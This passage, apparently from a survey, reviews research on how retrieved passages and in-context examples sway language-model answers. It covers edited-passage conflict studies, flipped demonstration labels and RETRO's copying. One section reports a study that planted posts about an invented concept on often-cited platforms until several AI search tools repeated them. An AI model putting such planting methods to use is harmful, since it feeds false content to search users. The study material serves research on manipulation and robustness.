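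Corpus substitution replaces the original answer with a random answer of the same type from the dataset, such as one person with another. A type swap uses an answer of a different type to deliberately produce nonsense, such as the United Nations guarding the gates of heaven in place of Saint Peter. Longpre and colleagues also tried other names for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter", which change the wording but not the fact. The edit has to replace every mention of the original answer, because a model that copies the old value from an unedited title will seem to have answered from memory.

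They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage. They then sorted its new answers into the original answer, the substitute and anything else, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

p_o is the share of original answers and p_s is the share of substitutes. If a model gives 20 original answers, 60 substitutes and 20 others, the ratio is 20/80, or 25%. The ratio excludes the 20 other answers. A model that gave 2 original answers, 6 substitutes and 92 others would have the same ratio, although the edit affected it very differently.

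Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of the other answers from corpus substitutions. In 19, the model had made up an answer that was not in the passage, and in seven it had picked out an unrelated phrase. The automatic scoring had missed eight that were the original or the substitute in slightly different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros".

### What made models keep the old answer

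Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a generator, on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question, then tested it on edited passages. The memorisation ratio, which measures how much the model relied on memory rather than the passage, was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. On the first two sets, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

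Type swaps also raised the ratio on familiar questions, especially when the original answer was a date or a number. When a name replaced a number, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time. Keeping it makes sense if the aim is a true answer, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that it may give some protection against obvious misinformation.

Training the generator on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often, raised the ratio. Adding edited passages to the training data cut it from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions, and raised accuracy on unedited questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%. How much a model relies on memory therefore depends a lot on what training has rewarded.

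Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the experiment with Fusion-in-Decoder, which can process a hundred passages at once. They replaced the answer in every passage that mentioned it. The table gives their results on Natural Questions. "Recall" is the share of questions for which at least one retrieved passage contained the answer, and "neither" is the share for which the model gave neither the original answer nor the substitute.

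| Passages in training / in test | Recall | Original | Substitute | Neither | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 48.5% | 10.1% | 61.1% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| 5 / 5 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 53.1% | 44.2% | 4.8% |
| 20 / 20 | 83.1% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 / 100 | 88.7% | 2.4% | 64.5% | 33.1% | 3.6% |
| 100 / 1 | 88.7% | 1.1% | 71.3% | 27.6% | 1.5% |

With many passages, the model rarely relied on memory. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the ratio fell from 34.8% with one passage to 8.5% with a hundred. Training seems to have been the main cause, because a model trained on a hundred passages had a low ratio even when tested with only one (last row of the table). Chen and colleagues conclude that models memorise little when the retriever usually finds the answer during training.

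The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substitute. In the table, the ratio with 20 passages was only 2.0%, but nearly half of the answers were of this kind. These models often failed to adopt the new answer even though they seldom returned to the old one.

Chen and colleagues also edited only some of the passages, so that the retrieved text contradicted itself. The model then tended to give the answer that matched its parametric memory. A low ratio when every passage is edited therefore doesn't mean that memory has no influence when passages conflict.

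### The susceptibility score

The memorisation ratio records only the answer that the model finally gives. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. For a question q and a context c, which is text placed before the question, they define a persuasion score:

ψ(c, q) = Σ_a p(a|c, q) log [p(a|c, q) / p(a|q)]

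The sum runs over the possible answers a. The term p(a|c, q) is the probability of an answer given this context, and p(a|q) is its average probability across contexts. The score is zero if the context leaves the probabilities at their average, and it grows as the context moves them away. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score of its contexts:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) ψ(c, q)

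This is the mutual information between context and answer, or how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer.

Suppose one context dates the lighthouse to 1874 and another, equally likely, dates it to 1891. One model gives "1874" a probability of 1 in both cases, so its susceptibility is 0. A second model gives "1874" a probability of 0.9 after the first context and 0.6 after the second, with the rest on "1891". Its average probability for "1874" is 0.75, the two persuasion scores are about 0.072 and 0.054, and its susceptibility is 0.063. If both models output their most probable answer, that answer is always "1874" and both have a memorisation ratio of 100%, so only the susceptibility score shows that the text affected the second model.

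The score also applies to individual questions, and to contexts that agree with the model or are irrelevant to the question. Du and colleagues calculated it for 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language, using both real and invented entities. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones for 73 kinds of fact with open-ended questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, although the correlation was weak (−0.23).

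These scores are approximate because Du and colleagues used only next-token probabilities. Only six of the 600 contexts in each set mentioned a given entity, so the averages mostly reflect the effect of text about something else. Someone studying retrieval would want contexts closer to what a retriever returns.

Familiarity may not be the best predictor of resistance. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports, using a similar persuasion score, that models resisted context most consistently on facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that this predicted resistance better than a fact's popularity did. This is awkward for retrieval, since developers often add it to keep changing facts up to date.

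### How far the edit departs from what the model expects

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied the size of the edit. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

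They tested six models from that time. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, both followed it about 90% of the time. Models accepted the document's answer less often when the edit was larger or when they had assigned a higher probability to their own answer without the document. Depending on the subject, a rise of 10 percentage points in that probability went with a fall of about 1 to 4.5 points in acceptance.

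One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 30 mg when given the original document and 45 mg when given a version edited to that dose. When the document was edited to give 3, 12 or 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

The size of the change does not explain every case. On a question about an Olympic speed-skating record, GPT-4o accepted a time ten times the one in the original document. The benchmark's answer, 49.45 seconds for 10,000 metres, is physically impossible. The trend across many questions is better evidence than any one example.

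The model also accepted the document's answer less often when prompted to use its judgement than when prompted to adhere strictly to the document. Adding four similar documents lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong answers from 58.2% to 38.3%, but made it more likely to give an answer that was neither its own nor the document's.

### False passages that hang together

Replacing a name can make a passage inconsistent. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, describe a sentence that makes London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. Given this sentence, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." They suspected that models resisted such passages because the passages were incoherent.

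Xie and colleagues asked each model questions without giving it any documents, and had it write down each answer with supporting background. They then chose a different answer to each question and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. They also dropped questions on which the model changed its answer after reading its own background text, so the remaining answers were fairly firm.

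Models often resisted the passages with swapped names but accepted the rewritten ones. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts from Wikidata, the memorisation ratio with two rewritten passages and no opposing evidence was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. It rose to 43.0% and 65.4% when the prompt held one passage for each side, and to 63.3% and 75.4% with two for each side. Xie and colleagues call this preference for evidence that agrees with the model's memory "confirmation bias".

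Coherence plausibly explains the difference between swapped names and rewritten passages, but the rewriting changed other things too. A passage that made Néma the capital of France also placed the royal palace there and cited the French government's website. These details make the text more coherent, but they also add evidence for the false answer. *MemoReason* notes that regenerated passages can also differ from the originals in sentence structure and in where the evidence appears. To isolate coherence, an experimenter would have to keep the amount and position of the evidence the same.

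### Models from 2025 and 2026

Most of the models above are several generations old. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five newer ones on 450 PopQA questions. Each prompt began with one false sentence, such as a claim that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock*, which Gus Trikonis directed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%, even though the prompts contained no long, persuasive passage supporting it.

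In another version, the model answered the question on its own before seeing the false sentence. Acceptance fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. All five models resisted more on popular subjects. Jeripity Venkata attributes the fall to the model having already committed to an answer. However, the second prompt also included a notice that a new source disagreed, which alone could have made the models more cautious.

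Instructions had a larger effect. The models followed the false sentence nearly every time when told to answer only from the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata also cites *Task Matters* (2025), in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained a plausible falsehood. Newer models can evidently have trouble ignoring text they are told not to rely on.

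Jeripity Venkata uses the different conditions to explain why earlier studies disagreed, but misreads one of the figures. Jeripity Venkata cites 47% from Longpre and colleagues as the rate of ignoring the document, but according to Chen and colleagues, it is the share of answers that gave the substitute. Only 17% kept the original, which makes a memorisation ratio of 27%. The gap between the early studies is therefore smaller than Jeripity Venkata's comparison suggests, though still substantial.

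Each of these prompts contained a single sentence chosen by the experimenter. A search agent could look for a second source when a value seemed doubtful, and a reasoning model could compare sources before answering. Acceptance rates from one-sentence prompts may therefore poorly predict how often either would accept a changed fact.

### Reading an answer that follows or resists the edit

If a model answers "Taiwan" after reading that the United States declared war on Taiwan, it must have used the passage, because it would be very unlikely to give that answer otherwise. When the substitute is more plausible, and especially when the question is yes-or-no, researchers need a control without the passage to check how often the model gives that answer anyway.

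Even then, following the edit doesn't show that the model relied on the original passage. A model that answers "1891" after the edit may still have recalled 1874 from memory when it was given the original passage. The edit shows only which source the model follows when its memory and the passage disagree. Following the edit also doesn't show that the model understood the passage. Chen and colleagues negated statements, such as one saying that the Buffalo Bills had won their division in 1995. Models still returned the old answer with high confidence, which suggests that they were picking out a likely-looking phrase.

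An answer that does not change with the edit is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the passage or may have processed the new value and rejected it. GPT-4o's answers about olanzapine fit the second possibility. It accepted a stated dose of 45 mg but rejected one of 300 mg, which it could not have done if it had ignored the document. The same reasoning applies to the general fall in acceptance as edits grow, since a model can respond to a value's implausibility only if it has processed the value.

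The effect of instructions supports this reading. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, models given the same false sentence answered very differently depending on whether the prompt asked for the document's answer or their own. Models that resisted the sentence when told to use their own knowledge followed it when asked for the document's answer, so they had the information needed to follow it.

Longpre and colleagues also compared the model's confidence before and after the edit. When the model kept its original answer, it was less confident with the edited passage in 62% to 76% of cases, depending on the set of questions. If the edit had no systematic effect, the figure should be near 50%. Some of the effect may come from disturbing the text rather than from the new fact. Even when Longpre and colleagues replaced a name with another name for the same thing, at least 15% of the answers exactly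 matched neither name, although 40% of a sample of these were the original answer in different words. A fair test would compare the confidence lost after a false edit with that lost after a harmless one.

Studies of models' internals also cast doubt on a strict division between memory and passage. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) studied attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and found that the most influential ones promote both memory and context at once. Earlier work had assumed that separate heads promote each. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes evidence that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. An answer may match only one source even though both affected the computation.

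A high memorisation ratio therefore shows that the passage often did not change the answer, but not that the model did not use it. To support the stronger claim, an experimenter would also need to show that the probabilities hardly changed, which a susceptibility score can measure.

### An invented concept on the open web

Users of commercial search tools can't edit the passages these tools retrieve, but they can publish new ones. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* with ten tools, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and the Chinese assistant Doubao. They invented a technical concept and checked that none of the tools could describe it and that it did not appear on the web. The models had no memory of the concept, so there was no original answer for the researchers' posts to replace.

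The researchers wrote posts about the invented concept, an opinion topic and an invented product, and placed them on nine publishing platforms that the tools often cite. Each post contained markers, distinctive phrases or numbers that would identify it as the source if they appeared in an answer. The researchers then asked the tools the same questions every day. Within seven days, eight of the ten tools had cited the posts about the concept. Only three cited the posts about the opinion topic, and three cited those about the product.

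The table covers answers from the day on which a tool first cited the posts on that topic.

| Topic | Tools that cited the posts | Answers citing them | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The opinion posts had to compete with existing discussion, and the questions about the product asked for comparisons and buying advice, which brought in other pages. Liu and colleagues think this competition weakened the effect, but they changed the topic and the type of question together, so they could not isolate the cause. The result for the concept did carry over to other invented topics. They tried ten more, including foods, places and entertainment, with three posts on each, and nine produced a citation or a marker in at least one tool.

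In the field, a post can also fail to affect an answer because the search tool never finds it or discards it before the model writes. In the laboratory experiments, the edited passage was always in the prompt. Liu and colleagues published matched articles on platforms that the tools cited often and on ones they cited rarely or never. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform appeared in answers first. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citations within a week. Such results provide little evidence about whether a model would have accepted the text if it had received it.

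The researchers also deleted their posts after eleven days. Citations fell, but Doubao kept citing posts about the invented concept for the remaining four days of the test. The tools may have stored copies or been slow to update their indexes. Removing a page from the web is a poor substitute for removing a passage from the prompt, because the experimenter can't tell when the model has stopped receiving the text.

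Some tools cited the posts without repeating any markers. After the first citation, Perplexity cited them in 37.1% of its answers about the invented concept, but none of those answers contained a marker. It may have retrieved the posts but made little use of them, or used other details and left the markers out. The concept existed nowhere else, so any accurate description of it would still have come from the posts.

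## Swapping the examples a model retrieves

Unlike a passage of facts, an exemplar is usually about a different case from the one the model is asked about. If the model is asked about one lighthouse and retrieves a question about another, answered "1902", a good answer will copy the format but not the year. In conversation, a retrieved reply may supply an idea or a turn of phrase, and a good new reply can stay close to it or differ from it. Neither copying an exemplar nor departing from it is wrong in itself, so an experimenter who swaps exemplars has to ask which of their features carried over to the output.

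### Ignoring and copying in conversation models

*Understanding and Improving the Exemplar-based Generation for Open-domain Conversation* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2021) studies chatbots that retrieve a human reply from a store of about 400,000 and write a new reply with it as input. Training raises the probability of the reference reply, the one a person actually gave in that conversation.

They describe two opposite failures and attribute both to the many good ways a conversation can continue. In one example, someone asks what kind of animals the other speaker takes care of. The reference reply mentions lions and monkeys, but a search based on the question finds "I raise two dogs." This exemplar suits the question but doesn't help predict the reference reply. After training on many such pairs, the generator learns to ignore exemplars, as happened with an early model called RetNRef.

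A later version, RetNRef-α, used the reference reply itself as an exemplar during training, so the generator could predict the reference by copying. It learned to copy tokens from any exemplar it received. Given an exemplar about how hard it is to get things done around coworkers, it wrote that "anything done with coworkers gets to get done with anything".

Han and colleagues proposed a training method, CORGE, that looks for exemplars between these extremes:

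1. It searches the store with the reference reply instead of the conversation, so that the exemplars resemble the reply the generator must predict.
2. It discards exemplars whose Jaccard similarity to the reference is above 0.6, and puts random replies in their place. Jaccard similarity is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both. In the animals example, this removes a sentence that repeats the opening of the reference and keeps "I work with lots of different animals."
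3. It weights each exemplar by its relevance to the conversation, because a search with the reference can also return sentences such as "He works with various people."

The training loss for a reference reply r and a conversation c is

L(r, c) = −log Σ_z P_R(z, c) P_G(r | c, z)

Here P_R is the relevance weight of exemplar z, and P_G is the probability that the generator gives the reference reply. The sum has the same form as the RAG formula, but Han and colleagues keep the retriever fixed. An exemplar with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the generator's training.

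They measured the reference reply's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the reply better. They did this with the reference itself as the exemplar and with an exemplar retrieved by searching with the reference. They also used a score called BLEU-2 to measure how much of the exemplar's wording reappeared in the model's reply.

| Model | Perplexity, reference as exemplar | Perplexity, retrieved exemplar | Overlap with exemplar |
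|---|---|---|---|
| Generator without exemplars | 13.79 | 13.79 | – |
| RetNRef | 8.52 | 13.37 | 0.030 |
| RetNRef-α | 3.06 | 16.99 | 0.319 |
| RetNRef with CORGE | 4.86 | 11.53 | 0.102 |
| CORGE without the similarity filter | 1.70 | 32.91 | 0.332 |
| CORGE without the search by reference | 8.66 | 13.82 | 0.034 |
| RAG | 11.84 | 14.91 | 0.015 |

With a retrieved exemplar, RetNRef predicted the reference hardly better than a generator with no exemplar. Its perplexity fell to 8.52 when the exemplar was the reference itself, so it did not ignore exemplars completely. RetNRef-α did very well when given the reference, but worse than the plain generator when given a retrieved exemplar. The two partial versions of CORGE support the diagnosis. Without the filter, the model copied even more than RetNRef-α, and without the search by reference, it ignored exemplars again.

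The evidence that CORGE makes better chatbots is weaker. CORGE's perplexity advantage comes from a test that used the kind of exemplar it trained on, which is found by searching with the reference reply, and a real conversation has no reference reply. Human judges compared CORGE models with other models on appropriateness and informativeness. Only five of the 22 results were statistically significant, and none of those five came from comparing a model with its own original version.

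Lewis and colleagues' RAG had followed its index closely on questions about world leaders, but it made almost no use of exemplars in open conversation. When Han and colleagues trained its retriever and generator together, the retriever's scores became nearly uniform, presumably because a generator that doesn't use exemplars gives the retriever no training signal.

*Contrast Matters* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model with similar examples in its context led to more "blind copying" than fine-tuning it with a contrast between similar and dissimilar examples.

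### Replacing parts of a demonstration

Users of general-purpose language models more often put examples in the prompt without training the model further. Researchers call these examples demonstrations when each pairs an input with its correct output, such as a film review with the label "positive".

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) altered one aspect of demonstrations at a time. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations, drawn at random rather than retrieved. They ran every model both as a "direct" model, which estimates the probability of each label given the input, and as a "channel" model, which estimates the probability of the input given each label.

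| What changed | Replacement | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing of inputs with labels | Labels drawn at random from the correct set | 0–5 |
| Input text | Random sentences from an unrelated corpus | 3–16 in most set-ups |
| Set of labels | Random English words | 5–16 (direct), 0–2 (channel) |
| Format | Inputs alone or labels alone | Most or all of the benefit |

Random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models evidently already associated a favourable review with the word "positive", and the demonstrations mainly showed them the kind of input text and the words to answer with. Changing the label words hardly affected channel models. Min and colleagues attribute this to these models never having to produce a label.

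MetaICL, a model trained specifically to learn from demonstrations, lost the least from random labels, 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suspect this training taught it to use the simplest features of demonstrations and ignore the rest.

Random labels are a fairly mild test. In a task with two labels, about half of them are still correct, so the demonstrations contain no consistent false pattern. When every label was wrong, the classification performance of one 6-billion-parameter model fell by nearly 10%, though it was still better than with no demonstrations. Results also varied by dataset, and the same model lost almost 14 points on one set of financial news with random labels.

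### Flipped labels

Reversing every label gives the model a consistent pattern that contradicts what the words mean. Wei and colleagues (2023) did this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, using 16 demonstrations per label on six two-label tasks. They scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy well below 50% meant the model had adopted the reversal. A model that is normally right 80% of the time would score 20% if it reversed every answer.

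OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Smaller models changed little and often stayed above 50%. The largest GPT-3 model fell only to about the level of guessing. Flan-PaLM models, which are PaLM models further trained to follow instructions, did not go below guessing either. But they learned arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than PaLM did, so the extra training seems to have strengthened both their ability to learn from demonstrations and their reliance on word meaning.

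Flipped labels can still affect small models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipping usually made predictions significantly worse when a model had beaten guessing with the original labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), eight flipped demonstrations lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews from 92.5% to 47.4%, so about half of its answers followed the demonstrations. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate would be zero for any model, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both.

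In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) separately measured how much a model follows its demonstrations and how much it follows the meaning of the words. They gave Qwen3 base models twelve demonstrations of simple distinctions, such as animals against food, and recorded the margin, which is the log-probability of the demonstrated label minus that of the other label. Half the sum of the margins with natural and flipped labels gives the influence of the demonstrations, R, and half their difference gives the influence of meaning, P.

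| Model size | Margin, natural labels | Margin, flipped labels | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the two influences were almost equal and cancelled out when they conflicted. Someone who looked only at its answers might conclude that it had learned nothing from the demonstrations, although they moved the margin about as much as word meaning did. Both influences grew with model size, but that of the demonstrations grew faster. At 8 billion parameters, the margin was 1.05, which means the model favoured the flipped label by a factor of nearly three. Krishna Kumar's Llama was about the same size, so the difference between the two models may be due to the tasks, the number of demonstrations or Llama's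 instruction training.

### When a retriever chooses the demonstrations

Labels matter much more when a retriever selects demonstrations for their similarity to the input. Min and colleagues and Wei and colleagues did not select demonstrations this way. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) repeated the random-label test using the training examples nearest to each input, and random labels now led to significantly worse performance than correct ones.

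They attribute this to a "copying effect", in which the model repeats the label of the demonstration most like the input. To measure it, they put the test input itself among the demonstrations, with a correct or wrong label. On product reviews, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J repeated that label 90.8% of the time when it was correct and 73.9% when it was wrong. The second figure is better evidence of copying, because GPT-J was wrong on only about 16% of these reviews when given ordinary demonstrations.

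Lyu and colleagues wanted to replace labelled data with retrieved sentences given random labels, so copying was a problem for them. They replaced each retrieved sentence with the one next to it in its source, and labelled the demonstrations "good" or "bad" when the model had to choose between "great" and "terrible". On the product reviews, the two changes together raised GPT-J's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.1%. Like CORGE, the method keeps exemplars related to the target while making exact copying less useful.

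Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, found the same tendency in four instruction-tuned models, including ChatGPT. When they deliberately chose demonstrations from the wrong classes, those that resembled the input did more harm than those picked at random. So similarity seems to determine how much weight a demonstration's label gets.

A retriever can also return demonstrations that all have the same label. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models with eight demonstrations labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or less in every model. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 42% of the time when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but never when all eight were. A model could reasonably infer from such a prompt that the answer is always "cat", so the result is better evidence of the danger of one-sided retrieval than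 of faulty reasoning.

### Changing one exemplar part by part

A hypothetical case shows how to separate these influences. A harbour authority uses a model to sort maintenance reports as "urgent" or "routine", and the instruction names both labels. A new report says that the fog signal has stopped. The retriever supplies one earlier report, labelled "urgent", which says that the lighthouse lamp went out at night. The model answers "urgent". The experimenter then makes one change at a time to the retrieved example.

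| Change to the exemplar | Model's new answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: a fire on the ferry, still "urgent" | "urgent" | The answer did not depend on the exemplar's topic |
| | "routine" | The exemplar's similarity to the new report had affected the verdict |
| Format: the label becomes "This report is urgent." | A full sentence, same verdict | The exemplar set the form of the answer |
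| | "urgent" | The form came from the instruction or from training |
| Label: "routine" | "urgent" | Knowledge of what counts as urgent outweighed the exemplar |
| | "routine" | The exemplar's label decided the verdict |

If the topic change has no effect, the model may be using the exemplar's label or ignoring the exemplar. A control with no exemplar would help separate these cases. Gao and Gao made comparable changes to the demonstrations given to Qwen3-4B. Replacing a demonstration's sentence with another of the same class and length moved the margin by only 0.08. Replacing it with one of the opposite class, which made its label wrong, lowered the margin by 2.87. The model was therefore using the sentence's class and very little else about it.

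If changing the label changes the answer to "routine", the model may have copied the word or inferred that this authority uses the two labels in reverse. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by giving the model a trivial report, such as one about peeling paint. The model will answer "routine" if it is copying and "urgent" if it has inferred a reversal. Even if changing the label doesn't change the answer, it may change the answer's probability, as it did in the smallest Qwen model.

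When there are several examples, their order also matters. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) records how often a model's answer matches the label of the most recent example. If the two often match and shuffling the labels does not affect accuracy, the model is probably responding to format and position instead of learning from the input-label pairs.

### What an exemplar can explain

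An example most reliably explains an output's form and its set of possible labels. Long and colleagues split the benefit of randomly chosen examples into three parts: keeping answers within the permitted labels, writing them in a form the scoring program recognises, and choosing the right label. The first two made up most of the benefit, and giving the examples wrong labels barely reduced either. Listing the permitted labels in the instruction usually helped about as much as giving examples. In Liu's experiments, examples with nonsense labels such as "vex" and "orb" led models to put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct word, "dog".

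An exemplar can also account for the wording of a model's output. Long and colleagues had the outputs in their demonstrations rewritten in a more formal style without changing their meaning. On summaries of chat conversations, a GPT-3.5 model's score for wording shared with human summaries fell from 32.3 to 27.6, close to the 26.4 it got with no demonstrations. This is indirect evidence that the model imitated the style, because a summary can also lose points by leaving something out. Han and colleagues' overlap scores are more direct evidence, but they lack a control for how much a reply would resemble the exemplar if the model had never received it.

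*What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models take content from retrieved programs by giving them five solved problems similar to a new programming puzzle. The resulting programs were no more similar to the retrieved solutions than programs written without them. The similar examples also did little to improve accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B solved 55.3% of the puzzles in Python without examples and between 52.5% and 56.6% with them, depending on the retriever. It could use a solution to the puzzle itself, solving 98.6% when the example was the correct answer.

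Retrieved code did help when the task was to complete a function in an existing software project. Relevant code from the same project raised Qwen2.5-32B's success rate from 15.2% to 36.8%, while random code from the project raised it only to 16.8%. The relevant code showed which functions the project already had and what its outputs should look like. Such an exemplar contributes facts, as a passage does, and can be tested in the same way. For example, an experimenter can change a function's name in the retrieved code and check whether the new name appears in the output.

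## Shared words or shared meaning in models trained with retrieval

Retrieval makes predictions much better in language models trained with it, but the retrieved text often repeats phrases from the text that the model has to predict. The improvement may therefore come from copying those phrases and not from using what the retrieved text says, just as a model can copy a function's name from retrieved code without using anything else in the code. Most of the evidence concerns RETRO, which takes in retrieved text through a separate encoder, and the nearest-neighbour model kNN-LM.

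### How RETRO uses its neighbours

Borgeaud and colleagues trained RETRO on texts of 32 chunks, each 64 tokens long. The retriever turns each chunk into a vector with BERT, an older language model, and finds its neighbours, the stored chunks with the closest vectors. It also returns the 64 tokens that followed each neighbour, because similar chunks may have similar continuations. Borgeaud and colleagues excluded neighbours that came from the document the model was training on, because their continuations could be the text it had to predict.

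The encoder processes each neighbour separately. When the main network predicts the second chunk, it uses the neighbours of the first chunk through cross-attention. At each position, it compares that position's vector with the vector of every token in those neighbours, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mixture to the position's vector. The network predicts the first chunk without retrieved text, since there is no earlier chunk to search with. The first chunk's neighbours can affect the thirtieth chunk as well as the second, because ordinary attention carries information forward through the text.

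Cross-attention only adds to the network's vectors, so an experimenter can skip it and run the rest as an ordinary language model. Borgeaud and colleagues also added retrieval to existing models by freezing their weights and training only the encoder and the cross-attention. Switching retrieval off in such a model restores the original exactly, which makes it a clean control. When RETRO is trained from scratch, its other weights are trained together with retrieval, so switching retrieval off gives only a close approximation of a model that never had it.

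### Loss on words that the neighbours share

Borgeaud and colleagues knew that copying could explain part of RETRO's advantage. For each chunk of test text, they found the longest run of tokens it shared with the ten most similar chunks in the training data. RETRO still beat an ordinary model on chunks that shared fewer than eight tokens in a row. It also had a small, steady advantage on a set of news summaries that did not appear in the training data. They concluded that RETRO both copies and generalises.

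However, a chunk of 64 tokens can contain many short shared phrases without any run of eight. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, therefore measured the effect on each token. They built their own version of one of the smaller RETRO models and ran it on the same text with retrieval on and off. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. For token x_i, the benefit of retrieval is

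ΔL_i = L_i(off) − L_i(on)

They grouped each token by n, the length of the longest run of tokens that ends with it and also appears in a neighbour. For example, a neighbour might contain "the keepers lit the lamp" when the model has to predict "each night the keepers lit the beacon". If each word is one token, "lit" has an n of 3, because "the keepers lit" is in the neighbour but "night the keepers lit" is not. "Beacon" has an n of 0 because it isn't in the neighbour. If the model used the neighbour's meaning, retrieval might still help it predict "beacon".

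Retrieval reduced the loss by 11% overall, by 42% on code from GitHub and by 3% on Wikipedia. Nearly all of the reduction came from tokens that also appeared in a neighbour. With retrieval on, the average loss at n = 5 was 6% of the loss at n = 0, and retrieval almost never made predictions worse when n was 3 or more. At n = 0, it improved some predictions and worsened others, with a slightly harmful net effect. Norlund and colleagues conclude that RETRO gains almost entirely by copying.

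The evidence for copying is strong where the shared runs are long, but the result at n = 0 is harder to interpret. Probabilities sum to one, so a model that raises the probability of words in its neighbours has to lower that of other words. This reduction could hide a real benefit from meaning. A model that uses a fact from a neighbour may also have to repeat a word. For example, if the neighbour says that a lighthouse "entered service in 1874" and the text continues "keepers first lit it in 1874", the model has to connect two different descriptions, yet "1874" counts as an overlapping token with an n of 2. Retrieval also helped on balance at short overlaps, and some of that benefit may therefore come from meaning.

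Norlund and colleagues used about 2.5% as much data as Borgeaud and colleagues, and they used the approximate control, a RETRO model trained from scratch with retrieval switched off. They suspect that larger models improve mainly on the tokens that do not overlap. If so, copying might account for a smaller share of the benefit in a larger model.

### Retrieving by shared words

If RETRO benefits mostly from shared words, a retriever that matches words should help it more than one that compares meanings. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) tested this on a similar model in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

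They first calculated how much retrieval lowered the perplexity of each chunk, and compared the reduction with two measures of similarity between the chunk and its neighbours. The reduction correlated with the number of shared tokens at 0.494 (Spearman) and 0.415 (Pearson), and with closeness in meaning, as measured by sentence vectors, at 0.328 and 0.134. The two similarity measures also correlated with each other, at about 0.5, so these figures alone cannot isolate the effect of shared words.

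They then changed the retriever without retraining the model.

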